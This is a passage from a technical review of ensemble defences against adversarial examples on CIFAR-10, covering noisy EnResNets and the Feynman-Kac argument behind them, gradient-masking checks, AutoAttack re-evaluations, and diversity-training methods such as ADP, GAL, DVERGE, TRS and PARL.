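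Averaging models ordinarily reduces variance, because networks trained from different random starting weights make somewhat different mistakes. If the sub-networks' margins on an image have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the average of $M$ has variance $\sigma^2\,[1+(M-1)\rho]/M$, which is $0.6\sigma^2$ for five networks with a correlation of 0.5. This can raise natural accuracy too, and Deng and Mu's theorem describes a gain of this kind. They also tested six existing ensemble methods on CIFAR-10, each with eight ResNet-20 sub-networks. In all six, averaging beat taking the highest score for each class, by 1.4 to 27.5 percentage points under AutoAttack at 8/255. They attribute the difference to the greater statistical stability of an average. But taking the highest score also prevents gradients from cancelling, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

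More weights would raise robust accuracy even without combining. Eight ResNet-20 sub-networks have about 2.2 million weights against 270,000 for one, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. Deng and Mu's theorem also compares two networks with a single network half their combined size. A fair test compares the ensemble with a single network that has the same total number of weights and the same training.

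Gradient masking, a known risk when sub-networks are combined by majority vote or averaged probabilities, raises measured robust accuracy without making the ensemble more robust. Masking is a likely explanation if an ensemble's measured robust accuracy is much higher than that of its sub-networks but its margin gradient is hardly shorter than theirs. An adaptive attack on the combined logits can test for it.

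## Training noisy ResNets together: the EnResNet method and its gains

An EnResNet is an ensemble of small ResNets with random noise in their hidden layers, trained together on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble. In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) reported that an ensemble of five noisy ResNet-20s reaches 51.48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 46.03% for one ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-20. Natural accuracy also rose, from 75.11% to 82.52%. Most defences lose natural accuracy as they gain robustness, so a rise in both is unusual. The method adds noise, averages several networks and increases the number of weights, and the paper includes most of the controls needed to separate these effects.

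### The training procedure

In an EnResNet, every residual block adds Gaussian noise to its output:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l) + \sigma\,\xi_l, \qquad \xi_l \sim N(0, I).$$

The network adds a separate random number to every hidden value and draws new ones each time an image passes through, both in training and at test time. The strength of the noise is proportional to the standard deviation of the hidden values, $\sigma = a\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_l + F(x_l))}$, where the designer chooses $a$. Wang and colleagues used $a = 0.1$ in their main experiments.

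The ensemble averages the outputs of $n$ such networks, each with its own weights and its own noise. Training is the joint min-max problem described earlier, with PGD as the inner attack. For each batch of images, the trainer

1. moves every pixel value by a random amount within the limit of 8/255;
2. attacks the ensemble with ten IFGSM steps of 2/255;
3. passes the attacked images through all the sub-networks and averages the outputs;
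4. computes the cross-entropy loss of the average and updates all the weights together.

The loss depends only on the average of the sub-networks' outputs, so no sub-network has to be right on its own. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 passes over 45,000 images and kept the version that did best on 5,000 held-out images.

Adding noise barely slows a network down. A noisy ResNet-20 took 1.6943 seconds to classify 1,000 images, against 1.6941 for an ordinary one, with the same peak memory. But $n$ sub-networks need $n$ times the computation, and in joint training they must all fit in the graphics card's memory at once. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the sub-networks of their largest model separately and averaged their outputs only at test time.

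### The diffusion equation behind the noise

The idea comes from the theory of differential equations. A ResNet moves an image's representation a little in each block. If there are $L$ blocks, one can think of block $l$ as the time $t = l/L$ and of the whole network as a path that follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \bar F(x, t), \qquad x(0) = \text{the image},$$

where $\bar F$ is the correction $F$ divided by the step length $1/L$. Let $u(x,t)$ be the output that the network will eventually give if the representation is at $x$ at time $t$. At $t=1$ it is the softmax of the last layer, and at $t=0$ it is the classifier itself. Since $u$ does not change along a path, it satisfies a transport equation, $\partial u/\partial t + \bar F\cdot\nabla u = 0$. If $\bar F$ varies sharply from place to place, two nearly identical images can follow paths that separate and end with quite different outputs. Wang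 and colleagues explain adversarial examples this way.

Their remedy is to add a diffusion term, which smooths $u$ in the way that heat evens out across a metal plate:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \bar F\cdot\nabla u + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u = 0.$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$. Nobody can solve this equation on a grid for an image with 3,072 values, but the Feynman-Kac formula gives the solution as an average over random paths:

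$$u(x,0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(x(1),1)\;\big|\;x(0)=x\,\big], \qquad dx = \bar F\,dt + \sigma\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. To simulate such a path, one adds a little Gaussian noise at every step, which for a ResNet means after every block. The average over many noisy passes then approximates the smoothed classifier. (A strict simulation would also multiply the noise by the square root of the step length, but the EnResNet rule has no such factor.)

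A one-dimensional example shows the smoothing. Suppose the score for the correct class jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0$, and $\bar F$ is zero, so that only the noise moves the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average score is $\Phi(x/0.1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its slope is at most 4. An attacker who can shift $x$ by 0.01 could flip the score from 0 to 1 without the noise, but can change the average score by at most 0.04 with it.

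### What the theorems cover

Two theorems accompany the argument. One, which Wang and colleagues take from a textbook on parabolic equations, says that for $\sigma \le 1$ and a small change $\delta$,

$$|u(x+\delta,0) - u(x,0)| \;\le\; C\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is positive but otherwise unspecified, and $C$ depends on the number of dimensions and the size of $\bar F$. At a limit of 8/255, a change to all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the ratio in the brackets can reach 17. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless $C$ is very small, and nobody has computed $C$ for a real network.

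The other theorem bounds the gradient of the solution by $e^{-\sigma^2}e^{\gamma}$ times a constant that depends on the last layer, where $\gamma$ depends on how sharply $\bar F$ varies. For $\sigma = 0.1$ the factor $e^{-\sigma^2}$ is 0.99, and it falls only to about 0.91 even if the noise from the nine blocks of a ResNet-20 accumulates. The noise tightens the bound by between 1% and 9%, far less than training can change it through $\gamma$.

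Both theorems also compare the equation with and without diffusion for the *same* $\bar F$, so they do not cover the change in weights that training with noise produces. They concern the exact average over infinitely many paths, whereas an EnResNet averages two or five. In the one-dimensional example, the average of two noisy passes still jumps, in steps of one half, at places that depend on the random noise.

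The theory also requires all the noisy passes to go through one set of weights, because $\bar F$ is a single function, but each sub-network in an EnResNet has its own set. A referee pointed this out in the reviews published with the NeurIPS 2019 paper. In the conference version, Wang, Yuan and colleagues concede the point and add an experiment with shared weights. One noisy pass gives 49.06% robust accuracy, an average of two gives 49.17% and an average of five gives 49.20%. The averaging that the Feynman-Kac formula requires therefore adds 0.14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues instead justify the separate weights by the extra capacity they give the ensemble.

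Two more experiments suggest that the diffusion equation inspired the method more than it explains it. According to the theory, more noise makes a smoother classifier. But over five runs per setting, an ensemble of two noisy ResNet-20s had a mean robust accuracy of 50.05% with noise of 0.05, 50.06% with 0.1 and 50.51% with 0.4. These differences are well within the spread between runs. With noise of 0.8, the mean fell to 43.51%.

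The other experiment removes the skip connections, which carry $x_l$ forward unchanged in each block. Without them the network doesn't move in small steps, so the comparison with a differential equation no longer holds. In *Sparsity Meets Robustness*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, Dinh, Bertozzi and colleagues (2020) found that two noisy ResNet-20s beat a single ordinary one in robust accuracy by 2.77 points with skip connections and by 2.70 without. They concluded that the connections are crucial because removing them lowered natural accuracy by 1.22 points for the ensemble and 0.62 for the single network, but the connections made practically no difference to the gain in robust accuracy.

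### The reported accuracies

The table lists the CIFAR-10 models of Wang and colleagues by size. All were adversarially trained at 8/255, and robust accuracy was measured under 20 IFGSM steps of 2/255. For the noisy models, the attacker averaged each gradient over five draws of the noise.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 75.11 | 46.03 |
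| One noisy ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 77.21 | 49.06 |
| Two ResNet-20s, no noise, joint training | 0.54 | 75.75 | 47.28 |
| Two ResNet-20s, no noise, separate training | 0.54 | 74.96 | 47.86 |
| Two noisy ResNet-20s | 0.54 | 80.34 | 50.06 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 78.89 | 48.85 |
| One noisy ResNet-44 | 0.66 | 82.03 | 51.83 |
| WRN-14-2 | 0.69 | 78.37 | 48.85 |
| Two noisy ResNet-44s | 1.32 | 82.91 | 51.86 |
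| Five noisy ResNet-20s | 1.35 | 82.52 | 51.48 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 82.19 | 52.02 |
| Two noisy ResNet-110s | 3.4 | 82.43 | 53.03 |

WRN-14-2 is a wide ResNet with 14 layers and twice the usual number of channels. The largest model combined two noisy ResNet-110s with a much bigger noisy wide ResNet, and reached 85.62% natural and 57.94% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 1.33 points above the best result published against this attack as of 2019. The wide ResNet alone reached 56.60%, so adding the two ResNet-110s gained 1.34 points.

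CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes with only 500 training images each. A single ResNet-20 has 46.02% natural and 23.23% robust accuracy on this dataset. An ensemble of two noisy ResNet-20s has 50.68% and 26.25%, and an ensemble of five has 51.72% and 27.80%. The gain in robust accuracy from the single network to the ensemble of five is 4.57 points, which is a little smaller than on CIFAR-10 but larger relative to the single network's robust accuracy.

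Wang and colleagues also report two other attacks, and the gains look bigger under both. Adding noise to a single ResNet-20 raises its accuracy by 3.03 points under 20 steps of IFGSM, by 4.46 points under one-step FGSM, and by 6.96 points (58.73% to 65.69%) under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the logit margin together with the size of the change. The Carlini-Wagner figure deserves little weight, because the attack ran for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006, which by a rough calculation lets it change a pixel value by only about four brightness levels, half of what the limit allows. This would also explain why every model did much better under it than under IFGSM. Since the gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger, it may be smaller still under an attack stronger than 20-step IFGSM.

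### Splitting the gain

The shared-weights experiment separates three sources of the 5.45-point gain in robust accuracy from five noisy ResNet-20s. Adding noise to a single network gives 3.03 points, averaging five noisy passes through that network adds 0.14, and giving each pass its own weights adds the remaining 2.28. For natural accuracy, the extra weights contribute the most, at 4.53 points, compared with 2.10 from noise and 0.78 from averaging.

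More than half of the gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from a change that does not involve ensembles. The gradient cancellation discussed in the previous section cannot explain this part of the gain, because there is only one network. The remaining 2.28 points could come from cancellation, lower variance or having five times as many weights, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

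Without noise, a second ResNet-20 adds 1.25 points of robust accuracy in joint training and 1.83 in separate training. With noise, it adds 1.00. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.35 points for two noisy ResNet-20s, so these three gains hardly differ, and there is no sign that noise makes the sub-networks complement each other better. A second sub-network does raise natural accuracy more with noise, by 3.13 points, compared with changes of 0.64 or −0.15 without it. Neither the diffusion theory nor the variance argument predicts this difference.

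Wang and colleagues conclude that ensembles without noise cannot improve accuracy much, but one of their own results counts against this. A ResNet-20 and a ResNet-44, trained separately without noise, together reached 51.47% robust accuracy, 2.62 points more than the ResNet-44 alone. The pair practically matched five noisy ResNet-20s with about two thirds as many weights. Under the other two attacks, it was only 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the ResNet-44 alone, and its natural accuracy was about a point lower, so the gain may be partly specific to the first attack. The result still deserves a re-test before anyone concludes that noise is essential.

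The benefit of a second noisy network also disappears quickly as the networks grow. For ResNet-44, one noisy copy reaches 51.83% accuracy and two reach 51.86%, a gain of 0.03 points for twice the weights. For ResNet-110, two noisy copies beat one ordinary network by 1.01 points, but without a figure for a single noisy copy, we can't tell how much of that gain comes from the noise. A ResNet-20 is too small to fit adversarial training well, so extra weights help it more. The ensemble matters far less in ordinary training. Without adversarial training, five noisy ResNet-20s reach 92.74% natural accuracy, against 92.59% for one noisy ResNet-20 and 92.10% for one without noise.

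### Against one network of similar size

Wang and colleagues argue that an ensemble of small networks is better than one deeper or wider network of the same size. Two noisy ResNet-20s, with 0.54 million weights in total, have 50.06% robust accuracy, compared with 48.85% for both ResNet-44 (0.66 million) and WRN-14-2 (0.69 million). The ensemble's natural accuracy is also higher, by 1.45 points over ResNet-44 and 1.97 points over WRN-14-2.

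But the two single networks have no noise, and the ensemble is ahead only when it has noise and the single network doesn't. With noise, one ResNet-44 reaches 51.83%, which is 1.77 points more than two noisy ResNet-20s of nearly the same total size. It is even slightly ahead of five noisy ResNet-20s, which have twice as many weights. Without noise on either side, ResNet-44 is also ahead, with 48.85% against 47.28% or 47.86% for two ResNet-20s.

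Under the strongest attack that Wang and colleagues used, a single ResNet-110 without noise reaches 52.02% accuracy and an ensemble of five noisy ResNet-20s reaches 51.48%, though the ResNet-110 has about a quarter more weights. The ensemble is more accurate by 0.33 points on natural images, 1.31 points under FGSM and 4.81 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. A defender with room for 1.5 million weights would have done at least as well against the strongest attack with one deep network.

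On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of two noisy ResNet-20s scores 26.25% and an ordinary ResNet-44 scores 25.81%. The 0.44-point gap is roughly what to expect between two runs of the same model. If noise helped a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-100 as much as it did on CIFAR-10, a noisy ResNet-44 would score higher than the ensemble.

Dinh and colleagues compared two noisy ResNet-20s with a ResNet-38 of almost exactly the same size (0.56 million weights). The noisy pair had 80.34% natural and 50.02% robust accuracy, and the ResNet-38 had 78.03% and 49.81%. The pair leads by 0.21 points in robust accuracy, but again only the ensemble used noise. They also retrained the ordinary ResNet-20 and got 47.25% robust accuracy instead of 46.03%. Five noisy networks reached 51.60% in the new runs, so their gain over the baseline is 4.35 points instead of 5.45. Baselines can differ by more than a point between papers, even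 when the papers share authors, so there is good reason to distrust comparisons decided by a single point.

The paper is mainly about pruning, which sets weights to zero to make a network smaller. Adversarial training makes pruning harder because it leaves fewer weights near zero. After ordinary training, 8.66% of a ResNet-20's weights are smaller than 0.001 in size, but after adversarial training only 3.64% are. Training with noise pushes more weights towards zero, so an EnResNet is easier to prune. Removing 53% of the channels from five noisy ResNet-20s lowered natural accuracy by 0.88 points and robust accuracy by 0.97 points.

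Their pruning results also allow a comparison that they do not make. With 70.55% of its weights set to zero, the pair of noisy ResNet-20s keeps about 160,000 weights, as does a single ordinary ResNet-20 with 39.92% set to zero. The pair has 77.78% natural and 49.26% robust accuracy, and the single network has 74.08% and 46.67%. The 2.59-point difference in robust accuracy is slightly smaller than the gain from adding noise to a single ResNet-20 in the earlier paper, so it is not evidence that two small noisy networks are better than one network that also has noise.

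### The authors' case against gradient masking

Random noise is a well-known cause of gradient masking, because each gradient the attacker computes comes from a noise draw that will not occur again. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over five draws and attacked EnResNets that had received only ordinary training. Under 20 steps of IFGSM, their accuracy was 0%, 0.02% and 0.03% for one, two and five sub-networks. Wang and colleagues concluded from this that gradient masking plays no important role.

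The test rules out severe masking, because these networks would have survived the attack if the noise had made gradients useless. It is not sensitive enough to rule out milder masking. After ordinary training, nearly every image lies so close to a decision boundary that even a weak attack succeeds, so a better attack could barely lower accuracy further. After adversarial training, many images lie just inside or just outside the attacker's reach, and an attack that wastes some of its steps will fail on images where a better one would succeed. The test would therefore not detect a masking effect of three points, the size of the gain from noise.

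Under one-step FGSM, the ordinarily trained noisy networks keep 27.93% accuracy with one sub-network and 28.75% with two, significantly more than an ordinary ResNet-20. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that noise makes even these networks more resistant. But a twenty-step attack reduces their accuracy to practically zero, so the noise only made the single step less effective.

The number of draws matters for the same reason. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value has an average over the noise that is 0.3 times its standard deviation. IFGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so a wrong sign moves the pixel value the wrong way at that step. The attacker gets the sign right 62% of the time with one draw, 75% with five, 91% with 20 and 99.9% with 100.

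Other evidence is more favourable to the defence. Attacks with twenty steps do more damage than attacks with one, as expected. White-box attacks also work much better than transfer attacks, whereas the reverse would often be true if the gradients were badly masked. Five noisy ResNet-20s classify 62.99% of images correctly when the attacker uses an ordinary ResNet-20 as a substitute, and 51.48% under direct attack. Dinh and colleagues also tried NAttack, which needs no gradients and searches for a probability distribution over altered images that mostly fool the network. It lowered accuracy to 45.88% for one ordinary ResNet-20, 49.35% for two noisy ones and 50.21% for five. These figures are all about a point lower than under IFGSM. It is normally a warning sign when a gradient-free attack does better, but here it also does better on the network without noise. Five noisy networks gain 4.33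 points under NAttack and 4.35 under IFGSM, which suggests that the gain is not specific to one kind of attack.

### The AutoAttack re-test

In 2020, Croce and Hein obtained the original ensemble of five noisy ResNet-20s from Wang's group and tested it with attacks adapted to random models. The two APGD attacks ran for 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws of the noise. Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that fresh noise often undoes the attack. They then classified each adversarial image five times and averaged the results.

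| Attack on five noisy ResNet-20s | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.39 |
| IFGSM, 20 steps, 5 draws (original paper) | 51.48 |
| APGD-CE | 48.81 |
| APGD-DLR | 49.37 |
| Square Attack | 78.61 |
| Worst case of the three AutoAttack components | 45.56 |

In the re-test, the ensemble's accuracy fell by 5.92 points to 45.56%. This was the smallest fall among the randomised defences, several of which lost more than 20 points, and it suggests that the ensemble has real robustness. The re-tested accuracy is below the 46.03% that Wang and colleagues reported for a single ResNet-20, but that comparison alone does not establish that the whole gain was an illusion.

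The single network's figure comes from the weaker attack, so that conclusion does not follow. AutoAttack would lower this figure as well. Croce and Hein re-tested CIFAR-10 networks without randomness, and those with fairly conventional adversarial training typically lost between 2.5 and 4.6 points. A ResNet-20 that another research group trained with a different method fell from 37.40% to 34.95%. If the ResNet-20 of Wang and colleagues lost a similar amount, it would score between about 41.4% and 43.6%, which is 2 to 4 points below the ensemble. This is an estimate, and the original attacks on those other networks were not all alike.

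Even this estimate is too favourable to the ensemble. Croce and Hein attacked the randomised models with the untargeted DLR loss in a single run, but used the targeted version on the others. On the other group's ResNet-20, the targeted version lowered accuracy to 34.96% and the untargeted one only to 37.01%. The number of draws may also have been too small. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack with 10 draws was far weaker than an ordinary attack with EOT against a different defence, which applies random changes to the input image. An attack on a random model should raise the *expected* loss, whereas AutoAttack stops when it has found an image that the model misclassifies once. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of other ensembles. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024)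 reports a case in which it left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a better attack left about 11.3%. That model had no adversarial training, so such a large drop is unlikely here, but 45.56% is still only an upper bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy.

Square Attack fails because of the noise. It lowered accuracy by less than four points, while on the other group's ResNet-20 it lowered accuracy from 78.91% to 44.33%. The attack keeps a random change only if the score improves, and when noise moves the score by more than the change does, that comparison is almost random. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes this protection for networks with noise in their hidden features. An attacker who repeats each query five or ten times and averages the answers regains part of the attack's effectiveness, even with the same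 total number of queries, but the defence keeps some advantage. This is a real benefit against attackers who can only send queries, but it does not help against white-box attackers. It also means that Square Attack cannot be used to check for masked gradients on noisy networks.

A proper measurement would take little compute because the networks are so small. It would compare five models trained with the same recipe: one ResNet-20 without noise, one with noise, an ensemble of five without noise, an ensemble of five with noise, and a single noisy network of about 1.35 million weights. The same attack should run on all of them, with the number of draws for the noisy ones rising from 20 to 80 to 320 until accuracy stops falling. Each model needs several training runs because differences of one point matter. It would also be useful to test the noisy models with the noise switched off. They would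 then be deterministic, so the full AutoAttack could run without averaging, and the result would show whether training with noise had made the weights more robust or the noise had only made the attack harder.

### Other networks with noise inside

Noisy layers were not new in 2019, as the NeurIPS referee remarked. Liu, Cheng et al. (2018) had already proposed Random Self-Ensemble, which is in effect the shared-weights version of EnResNet without the differential equations. They describe it as an ensemble of infinitely many noisy models that takes no extra memory. In *Parametric Noise Injection* (2019), He, Rakin and Fan had the network learn its noise strength along with its weights by gradient descent during adversarial training. They too found higher natural and robust accuracy than with plain adversarial training, which fits the finding that a single noisy ResNet-20 gains about 3 points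 without an ensemble.

The measured accuracy of defences in this family depends heavily on how many noise draws and iterations the attacker uses. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a noise-injection defence on CIFAR-10 that keeps 40% accuracy or more when the attacker optimises against a single draw of the noise, but 0% when the attacker optimises over many draws and many iterations. That attack minimises the ℓ2 size of the change instead of keeping within a fixed ℓ∞ limit, so the figures are little guide to EnResNet's level of robustness, but the direction of the effect is the same. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), which proves robustness guarantees for networks with random noise, uses an attacker that averages over 80 draws, compared with the 5 that Wang and colleagues used in the same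 year.

EnResNet's noise is equally strong in every direction within a layer, whether or not attacks tend to push the hidden values that way. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead computes the noise covariance from the differences between a network's activations on natural and altered images, so the noise is strongest in the directions that attacks use. This structured noise gave better robustness than unstructured noise under a wide range of attacks, and covariances computed from one kind of adversarial attack also helped against others. The benefit depended on the strength of the noise and the layer that received it, whereas EnResNet uses one rule for all blocks.

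## Training undefended sub-networks to have different weaknesses

An EnResNet relies on adversarial training, so its natural accuracy stays about ten points below that of the same networks after ordinary training. Diversity training is meant to avoid this loss. Each sub-network remains easy to fool on its own, but training pushes the sub-networks towards different weaknesses, in the hope that no single small change will fool enough of them to fool the ensemble. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the loss from adversarial training in *DVERGE*. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-20s reached a natural accuracy of 93.9% after ordinary training, but only 77.2% after adversarial training as an ensemble at 8/255.

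They explain the gap with an idea that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Images contain patterns that predict the class well, but people cannot see these patterns and tiny changes can reverse them. Ordinary networks use these non-robust features, and networks trained on the same data tend to use the same ones, which is why attacks transfer between them. Adversarial training makes a network stop using them, which lowers its accuracy on unmodified images. Diversity training lets the sub-networks use them but pushes each towards a different set.

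### ADP: different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, work on the output probabilities. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), lets the sub-networks agree on the correct class and pushes them to disagree about the others. For each training image, take the probabilities that sub-network $m$ gives to the wrong classes, scale this vector to length 1, and put the $M$ vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $\tilde P$. The loss is

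$$-\sum_m \log p_y^{(m)} \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta\,\log\det(\tilde P^\top \tilde P).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k\log\bar p_k$, is high when the ensemble spreads its probability over many classes. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two sub-networks it equals $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors, so it is 0 if both divide their wrong-class probability in the same proportions and 1 if they put it on entirely different classes.

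The volume term needs the entropy term because it depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes, so the sub-networks could satisfy it while giving the correct class almost all the probability. The entropy term forces some probability onto the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues derived the ideal outcome for networks of unlimited capacity. With three sub-networks, ten classes and their settings of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, every sub-network gives the correct class about 59% of the probability. Each also gives about 14% to each of three wrong classes, and no two sub-networks share a wrong class. The method is called "adaptive" because the division of wrong classes can change from one image to the next.

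Each training step passes the same batch through all sub-networks and updates each of them on the joint loss. This loss adds only about 10% to training time because its determinant is that of an $M \times M$ matrix.

This loss separates the sub-networks' outputs at the training images but doesn't constrain how those outputs respond when an image changes. Pang and colleagues' comparison also suggests that disagreement accounts for the smaller part of the gain in accuracy. Under PGD at a limit of 0.01, the entropy term alone raised accuracy from 23.4% to 43.2%, and the volume term added another 5.2 points. They note that the entropy term alone already makes the sub-networks more diverse. But it also makes the ensemble less confident, which changes the loss that the attack follows.

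### GAL: gradients that point different ways

Kariyappa and Qureshi act on the input gradients directly. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of sub-network $m$'s cross-entropy loss $L_m$ with respect to the image. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is the second term in

$$\frac1M\sum_m L_m \;+\; \lambda\,\log\sum_{i<j}\exp\big(\cos(g_i, g_j)\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine similarity among all pairs, so training works hardest on the two sub-networks that are most alike.

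Lowering this term means differentiating a gradient a second time, with respect to the weights. That works badly with the ReLU activation, whose slope is zero for negative inputs, because many entries of $g_m$ are then zero and no learning signal passes through products with zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on copies of the images with Gaussian noise added, so that the gradients would point in different directions around each image as well as at it.

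### DVERGE: learning from each other's weaknesses

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient directions are a poor measure of what sub-networks have in common. Their method, DVERGE, extracts the non-robust features that one sub-network uses and teaches the others to ignore them. It starts from sub-networks that have already had ordinary training. For each batch, the trainer

1. draws images $x$ and, separately, source images $x_s$ with labels $y_s$;
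2. alters the source images, for each sub-network $j$, until its hidden layer $l$ responds as it does to $x$:
$$x'_j = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\big\|_2^2;$$
3. updates every sub-network $i$ on the images made from the others, with the source labels, to minimise $\sum_{j\ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$.

Suppose $x_s$ shows a cat and $x$ a truck. The altered image still looks like a cat to a person, but it contains the invisible patterns by which sub-network 1 recognises trucks, so sub-network 1 classifies it as a truck. Sub-networks 2 and 3 learn to classify it as a cat, and so learn not to rely on those patterns.

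The search in step 2 takes ten PGD steps with momentum, and the trainer picks a new layer at random in each epoch (one pass through the training data). The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.07 for three sub-networks and 0.05 for five or eight, about twice the usual test limit of 8/255. The loss uses no unaltered images and has no separate weight for diversity, so $\epsilon$ controls diversity instead.

DVERGE is close to adversarial training, except that each sub-network learns from attacks on the others. Yang and colleagues point out that a sub-network can lower this loss by switching to other non-robust features, without learning robust ones. Their experiment with the choice of layer shows that sub-networks do both. When they used only the last block of layers, attacks transferred less between the sub-networks, but the ensemble kept only 31.0% accuracy under white-box PGD at 0.01. With only the first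 block, each sub-network became harder to fool by itself, and the ensemble kept 39.3%. Part of DVERGE's gain therefore comes from more robust individual sub-networks and would exist without any diversity.

### TRS: misaligned gradients and smoothness

The theorems in *TRS* limit transfer only if the sub-networks are smooth as well as misaligned, and the training loss has a term for each condition:

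$$\frac1M\sum_m L_m + \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\lambda_1\,|\cos(g_i,g_j)| + \lambda_2\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla L_i(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla L_j(\hat x)\|_2\big)\Big].$$

TRS penalises the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so it pushes gradients towards being orthogonal. GAL instead pushes the similarity towards −1. The TRS researchers worried that two sub-networks with exactly opposed gradients would disagree around the image, making training unstable. The drawback of stopping at orthogonal gradients is that an averaged ensemble gains most from opposed gradients, because they cancel.

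The inner maximization uses six PGD steps to search within a radius $\delta$ of the image for the point where the gradients have the largest norm. The radius grows during training.

The smoothness term accounts for nearly all of the robustness to PGD. On CIFAR-10, under 50 steps of PGD at 0.02, an ensemble trained with the smoothness term alone kept 13.8% accuracy, and adding the cosine term raised this to 15.1%. The cosine term helped more under one-step FGSM at 0.04, where it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.9%.

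### PARL: differences in the early layers

The pairwise adversarially robust loss of Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *PARL*, applies the cosine penalty inside the network. A later version appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025 under the title *Guardian of the Ensembles*. The description and figures here are those of 2021. For sub-network $m$ and layer $l$, add up all the layer's outputs and let $h_m^l$ be the gradient of this sum with respect to the image. The loss, averaged over the training images, is

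$$\sum_m L_m + \gamma\sum_{i<j}\sum_{l=1}^{7}\cos\big(h_i^l, h_j^l\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

The reasoning is that a network's loss gradient passes through all its layers, so differences in the early layers should carry through to the end. The penalty is only loosely tied to that gradient, because it involves neither the loss nor the label. Measured similarity between the sub-networks' hidden layers dropped markedly in the early layers.

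Applying the penalty to fewer layers gave higher natural accuracy (92.45% with three layers, against 91.09% with seven) but considerably lower resistance to transfer attacks. Each $h_m^l$ is reused for every pair of sub-networks, so the number of gradients to compute grows only linearly with the number of sub-networks.

### The gains as first reported

All numbers in the table are for ResNet-20 sub-networks on CIFAR-10. Each arrow goes from the result for an undefended ensemble to the result for a defended ensemble of the same size, except for TRS's white-box result, which is compared with DVERGE.

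| Method | Sub-networks | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 93.2 → 93.4 | tested only between sub-networks | PGD, 10 steps, 0.01: 23.4 → 48.4 |
| GAL | 5 | 88.9 → 84.0 | strongest of five attacks, 0.03: 8.6 → 50.0 | none reported |
| DVERGE | 3 | 93.9 → 91.3 | 30 attempts per image, 0.03: 0 → 51.0 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.01: 1.1 → 37.4 |
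| TRS | 3 | 94.1 → 86.7 | 18 attempts per image, 0.03: 0 → 65.8 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.01: 37.1 (DVERGE) → 50.5 |
| PARL | 3 | 93.1 → 91.1 | PGD, 50 steps, 0.07: 1.6 → 15.7 | plotted only, "still quite low" |

ADP is the only method that did not reduce natural accuracy, but its evaluation was the weakest. Under Pang and colleagues' attack, their undefended baseline kept 23.4% robust accuracy, when it should have kept almost none. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. Yang and colleagues ran 50 larger steps from five random starts on an undefended ensemble of the same size, and it kept 1.1%. The baseline in a defence paper is therefore worth checking before the defended figure. With five sub-networks, the gain from ADP under Pang and colleagues' attack shrank from 25.0 points to 6.8, mostly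 because the undefended ensemble did better. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also notes that Pang and colleagues left out adaptive black-box attacks, in which the attacker works from a synthetic model of the defence.

Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test GAL against white-box attacks or against transfer attacks that start from another diverse ensemble. Their results also weaken the case for GAL, because an ensemble trained on FGSM examples made from one fixed, pre-trained model beat it on both natural accuracy (87.9%) and accuracy under the strongest transfer attack at a limit of 0.03 (65.9%). Adding GAL to that ensemble raised its accuracy under attack to 71.3% but lowered its natural accuracy to 84.7%. At a limit of 0.09, GAL alone kept only 11.7% accuracy.

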